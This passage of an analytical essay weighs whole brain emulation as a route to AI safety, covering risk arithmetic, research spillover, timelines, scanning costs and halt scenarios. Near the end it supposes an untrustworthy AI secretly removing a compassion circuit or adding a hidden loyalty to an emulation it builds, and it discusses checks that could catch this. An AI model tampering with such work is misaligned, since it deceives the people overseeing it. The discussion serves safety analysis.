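If longer trials between rounds halved the risk, the chance would rise to about 80%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why patience matters. The researchers could instead stop early and ask slightly smarter emulations to design a safe AI. Either approach works only if everyone who can alter emulations is equally patient. The first people to try may not be that patient, since they would have accepted a scan that destroys the brain and would have to tolerate large numbers of damaged copies.

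Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, expects an emulation to improve itself much more slowly than an AI that engineers designed, because the brain's messy structure limits which changes are possible. That would give people more time to intervene. But the 2026 memo argues that the effects of making a person much more intelligent may be harder to interpret than changes to an AI whose structure engineers chose, because this is a far larger intervention than the small chemical changes that can alter someone's personality.

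### The second transition

Bostrom's main objection in *Superintelligence* is that emulation does not remove the need to build other AI safely. As 80,000 Hours summarizes it, AI designed from scratch may end up more capable than emulations, so somebody may still develop it. Humanity then has to survive two dangerous transitions if emulations come first, but only one if designed AI does, because a safe superintelligence could manage the later arrival of emulations.

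Whether the detour is worthwhile depends on how much safer emulations make the second transition. Let $a$ be the risk of disaster from designed AI if it comes first, $e$ the risk from emulation itself, and $x$ the risk from designed AI if emulations already exist. Emulation first is safer if

$$(1-e)(1-x) > 1-a, \quad\text{or}\quad x < \frac{a-e}{1-e}.$$

If $a$ is 30% and $e$ is 10%, $x$ has to be below about 22%. Emulations would therefore have to reduce the later risk by more than a quarter to make up for the danger they add. The table keeps the risk from emulation at 10% and varies the other. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates.

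| Risk from designed AI without emulation | Later risk at which the two routes are equally safe | Reduction this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 11% | 44% |
| 30% | 22% | 26% |
| 60% | 56% | 7% |

Pursuing brain emulation first is most attractive to people who are very worried about designed AI. For someone who puts the risk from designed AI at 60%, emulations need to help only a little to make this approach worthwhile, but someone who puts the risk at 10% cannot gain from pursuing emulation first.

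Eth accepts that a second transition would follow and thinks it would be the more dangerous one, but still prefers that emulation come first. Psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in a human mind. A single bad emulation would also be less dangerous than a bad designed AI, since billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. This is less reassuring about a mind that can copy itself. Emulated people chosen for their intelligence and ethics would then manage the second transition, with more time to think. They could give an AI far more examples of human judgment to learn from than biological people could. Eth argues that if they failed to make it safe, biological humans would have been even less likely to succeed.

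This last argument compares abilities but leaves out incentives. Eth draws on Hanson's forecast that emulated workers would be more patient, more trustworthy and less prone to mistakes than people today, which should help. But Hanson's economy is also much more competitive than ours, and Eth concedes that its firms might treat safeguards as a luxury. Excellent researchers at a firm close to bankruptcy may build a more dangerous AI than ordinary researchers who have years to work on it.

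### When the research helps someone else first

The arithmetic so far assumes that people who try to build emulations succeed. Yudkowsky commented that everyone at workshops following a Singularity Summit wished emulation could come before other AI, but they could not see how to make that happen. The neuroscience needed for an emulation seemed likely to let somebody build neuromorphic AI first, and that AI would have neither a human upbringing nor faithful human emotions.

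*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this into an argument against the whole field. Some parts of the brain will be much easier to reproduce than others, so researchers will have partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how one kind of neuron learns, long before anyone can copy a person. AI companies could combine these with their own methods and would not need the parts that make people humane. The post argues that a finished emulation would be well worth its risks, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects that made real progress would end up in that range.

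We can extend the earlier example to include this risk. Suppose a successful emulation project would reduce the later risk from designed AI to 10%, so that the total risk is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%$. Suppose a failed project would raise the risk from 30% to 35% by helping to produce neuromorphic AI. If the project succeeds with probability $s$, it is worth attempting only if

$$0.19\,s + 0.35\,(1-s) < 0.30, \quad\text{or}\quad s > 31\%.$$

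If failure would raise the risk by only one percentage point, a success rate above about 8% is enough. The required success rate therefore depends heavily on the size of the spillover.

Neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI so far. The post's author agrees, but attributes this to how little neuroscientists have yet managed to emulate. The post mentions Flourish, a company that reportedly has $500 million in funding and employs a neuroscientist who hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". The 2026 memo, however, estimates that investing $100 million in emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. These views are compatible, because the memo estimates the average effect of a modest investment, most of which would produce little that AI companies could use, whereas the post is about a project that comes close to success.

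Keeping a project's results secret would be hard because it would need years of work from many specialists, who could leave and take their knowledge with them. Copying the brain without learning how it works would also be hard because researchers would have to test small pieces along the way. Anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful part of one.

### Which brain research to speed up

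Byrnes agrees that an organization trying to emulate a complete human brain would probably do harm, but defends mapping the brain's wiring. Byrnes thinks that much of the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that a map of it mostly records what one animal has learned rather than how it learned. Thousands of smaller studies have already examined the cortex closely, so a huge map would give AI companies little they could not already find. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a few thousand groups of neurons with specialized jobs, some of which presumably underlie compassion and other social instincts.

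A comment under the same post, evidently by Byrnes, says that researchers carefully characterize only about ten of these groups a year. If there are 3,000, characterizing them all at that rate would take three centuries. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each one does. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also want to map these deeper structures, because the circuits for reward, self-control and social behavior could suggest how to give AI better goals.

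Byrnes adds that companies can build powerful AI without this knowledge, so they have little reason to look for it, and it may not be found in time unless someone deliberately pursues it. The post's author replies that people have often justified research that speeds up AI by promising a larger benefit to safety, and that funders have been bad at judging such promises. The author also doubts that studying social instincts would solve the hardest part of the problem, which is what happens to a mind's values as it becomes far more intelligent and changes itself.

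Byrnes's distinction is useful because it lets us judge each brain research project by what somebody could build with the results, rather than judging all brain research together. By that test, mapping the hypothalamus looks much safer than working out how synapses in the cortex change during learning. But an emulation that can learn needs both, so Byrnes's argument supports brain mapping as a source of ideas for designing AI more than it supports emulation.

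Eth favors speeding up a different technology, nanoscale neural probes, which nobody has yet built. They would record what happens inside and between the neurons of a living brain. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely without them, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and may differ in cells studied in a dish. Neuromorphic AI, a related but dangerous technology, could probably do without such detail, since engineers can replace any part of the brain they don't understand with their own designs. Better probes should therefore help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI.

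They would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with designed AI, but Eth expects this to matter less. Emulation and neuromorphic AI depend on similar science and would probably arrive close together, so a few years' help could easily change which came first. Designed AI is more likely to arrive at a quite different time, so the same help would rarely change whether it came before or after them.

This has two problems. Probes that recorded changes in living synapses would reveal the brain's learning rules, which the LessWrong post describes as especially dangerous. And designed AI is now so far ahead that it may not matter which of the other two comes first.

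Eckersley and Sandberg argue more broadly that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its impact more gradual. The 2026 memo's figures illustrate this. All the AI chips expected to exist at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20. The memo's forecast for the end of 2027 is enough chips for 5,000. If the stock then doubled every two years until 2047, it could run about five million. The owners of an emulation that arrived then could go from one copy to millions as fast as they could obtain the chips.

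They suggest more tentatively that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably, no single person's copies would get as much of a head start.

Slower computers would also make emulations less useful for safety research. The 4,000 years of thought in Salamon's example depend on the abundant fast hardware that Eckersley and Sandberg would prefer to avoid. An early emulation might be fairly harmless but not much help, while a late one could do far more good and far more harm. The argument also compares early and late emulation in a world where little else competes for chips. Today, other AI can use any computer that becomes available, whether or not emulations ever arrive.

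### The timetable as of December 2026

Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 survey of the field, gives rough dates in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. If researchers first emulate a brain with under a million neurons, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons says a human emulation could be 20 to 50 years away. The memo quotes this forecast and adds that it seems to describe a generic human brain with synapses that never change, rather than a particular person who can learn.

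Other advanced AI is much closer than brain emulation. In December 2026, AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof as correct. The memo's author expected human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and found essentially no overlap between forecasts for human-level AI and forecasts for brain emulation.

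A few people have been far more optimistic about emulation. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought that scanning one could take a year and cost less than $100 million. With 2028 approaching, nobody has mapped even a whole mouse brain. The workshop report listed three conditions for trying to get emulation first: advanced AI must not be very close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a great deal, and the effort must not create other serious risks. The first condition already looks doubtful, and the dispute about spillover concerns the third.

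Arriving late would also put emulations at an economic disadvantage. Jacob Cannell told the same workshop that an emulation has to cost no more than other AI to be economically viable. According to the memo, the chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Such a model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours, at $40,000 an hour. Even a hundredfold saving would leave the emulation thousands of times more expensive. Governments would also find it hard to persuade companies to give up designed AI by offering them emulated workers. That idea made more sense when neither designed AI nor emulations existed.

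The original plan was for emulated researchers to work out how to build the first advanced AI safely. That is therefore very unlikely to happen unless something greatly speeds up emulation or holds back other AI.

### Dalrymple's crash program

In 2023, David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, proposed a crash program that might produce human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses the proposal in detail.

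Dalrymple first argues that a scan can ignore most of a cell's contents but has to measure the many kinds of protein in the cell's membrane that control how it responds to signals. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else that matters to a quick reaction must therefore be electrical, and the voltage differences in brain tissue are across cell membranes.

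Researchers would expand slices of preserved brain, attach fluorescent labels to certain proteins, and photograph the slices with light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer at a time. They would develop the method on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Because an organoid can be thin enough to see through, they could record its activity while it was alive, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recording. They would use machine learning to find how to predict activity from scans.

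Expanding the tissue 11-fold in each direction turns 1,400 cubic centimeters of brain and spinal cord into about 1.9 cubic meters. A microscope covers about $10^{-14}$ cubic meters a second, so finishing in ten years, or about $3 \times 10^8$ seconds, would take

$$\frac{1.9}{10^{-14} \times 3 \times 10^8} \approx 600{,}000$$

microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost about $120 billion. The dialogue also mentions a total of around $500 billion over 15 years.

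X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, could make the scan much cheaper. The dialogue estimates that 300 X-ray beamlines at $10 million each could scan a brain in ten years for $3 billion, assuming that engineers make them ten times faster. (Its own inputs give closer to 360 beamlines, a small difference at this level of precision.) The researcher Logan Collins has suggested that a single beamline could scan a human brain in about a year, which is about 1/3,000 of the beamline time. Some of the gap comes from how far each plan expands the tissue, and the dialogue suggests that Collins is probably too optimistic about the rest. But X-rays can distinguish few kinds of protein, so this method works only if the shape of a neuron reveals which proteins it has. The 2026 memo suggests that faster light microscopes could also reduce the cost of a scan, to about $4 billion.

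Money may not be the main obstacle, at least by the standard of the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies now invest in AI. Dalrymple gave membrane proteins about a 70% chance of delaying the project, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, about a 30% chance. Other participants worried more about the cycle of experiment, scan and simulation. When a model doesn't match living tissue, researchers have to find out whether the cause is the scan, the software, the biology or something nobody knew about. AI can speed up this checking, but finding unknown causes is the hardest part to automate.

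The argument from reaction times also has a serious gap. A reader of the dialogue objects that the things we most care about take minutes of thought and may require synapses to change. The dialogue compares one possible emulation to the patient H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories after brain surgery. An emulation with that condition could answer questions, but it could not spend 20 years learning how to make AI safe. Notes could help it a little, as they would help copies whose owners regularly reset them.

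Even if the program succeeded completely in 2040, that would be 13 years away, so it is more useful as a list of experiments that would show whether emulation is feasible. Trying to emulate an organoid, for example, would cost very little by comparison and could reveal early on that a scan leaves out something essential.

### Emulation during a halt to AI development

If governments stopped the development of more advanced AI, emulation would have time to catch up. The 2026 memo considers this the best case for investing in it, but still finds the investment poor value. It assumes that the halt begins once AI is good enough to help finish an emulation in about 12 months, and that the halt has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month. If the emulation takes $T$ months to build, the halt lasts long enough with probability $e^{-hT}$. Finishing a little earlier, by $\Delta$ months, raises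 this probability by about

$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}, \quad\text{which is at most}\quad \frac{\Delta}{eT}.$$

The memo guesses that $100 million spent beforehand would save only 0.3 months, because advanced AI would redo most of the work anyway. With $T = 12$, this raises the probability by at most 0.9 percentage points. The memo also gives only a 1% chance both that emulations would be useful and that countries would agree on a halt. Overall, it estimates that the $100 million would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about three in a million.

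The result depends heavily on when the halt begins. If governments stopped AI before it could do most of the work, building an emulation might take decades. A halt that lasts ten years on average has a 90% chance of lasting at least one year but only a 14% chance of lasting 20. Research done before the halt would then be much more valuable. If it cut the time needed from 20 years to 15, the chance of finishing before the halt collapsed would rise from 14% to 22%.

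Opinions differ on how likely a long halt is. Byrnes thinks it extremely unlikely that every country would shut down basic AI research, much of which consists of small experiments and published papers. The LessWrong post expresses hope that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could at least delay dangerous AI significantly.

A halt that exempted emulation would also be hard to enforce. The exemption would attract researchers who could no longer work on other AI, and some of what they learned about the brain would help anyone who wanted to build neuromorphic AI in secret. According to the memo, each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end chips, and the same chips could train or run forbidden AI. Inspectors would therefore have to check what every emulation laboratory was computing. Governments could allow brain scanning and postpone research on learning rules, but emulations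 could not learn until they lifted that restriction.

### Emulation built with the help of AI

The remaining possibility is to let AI build the emulation, an idea that Salamon had already raised in 2011. Advanced AI could take over the tracing, the modeling and much of the engineering, but it could not make neurons grow faster. The memo estimates how long the physical work would take if human-level AI existed already:

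| Stage | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Every correction means another scan and more tests |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue chemically takes weeks |

The stages mostly have to follow one another, so their durations add up to 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, about six months might be possible if everything worked the first time. Testing the method on monkeys as well would take longer. AI would keep improving, so by the time the first emulation was ready, there would be AI systems more capable than the ones that had helped to build it.

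The people in charge would also have to trust the AI not to alter the emulation's motives. An untrustworthy AI could leave out a circuit that makes someone care about strangers, or add a hidden loyalty, and people might not be able to find the change among trillions of synapses. If they had AI they could trust that far, they could ask it to help with AI safety directly and would have much less need for an emulation.

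An AI that nobody would trust to run a government could still do much of the work of emulating a brain, because some jobs require less trust than others. People can check an AI's tracing by tracing a random sample of neurons themselves, and they can test its model of a neuron against living cells that were not used to build the model. Separate AI systems from different developers could also reconstruct the same scan, and people could look for errors or tampering where the results differ. These checks are weakest for motives, since nobody knows which circuits to inspect, and systems trained in similar ways might make the same mistake.

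Emulations made this way would arrive too late to guide the first development of advanced AI, and they would cost far more than AI that could do the same work. They would be useful only for decisions where people wanted the judgment of a particular person. For most of those decisions, people could ask someone living instead, which would cost less and would not require a fatal scan.
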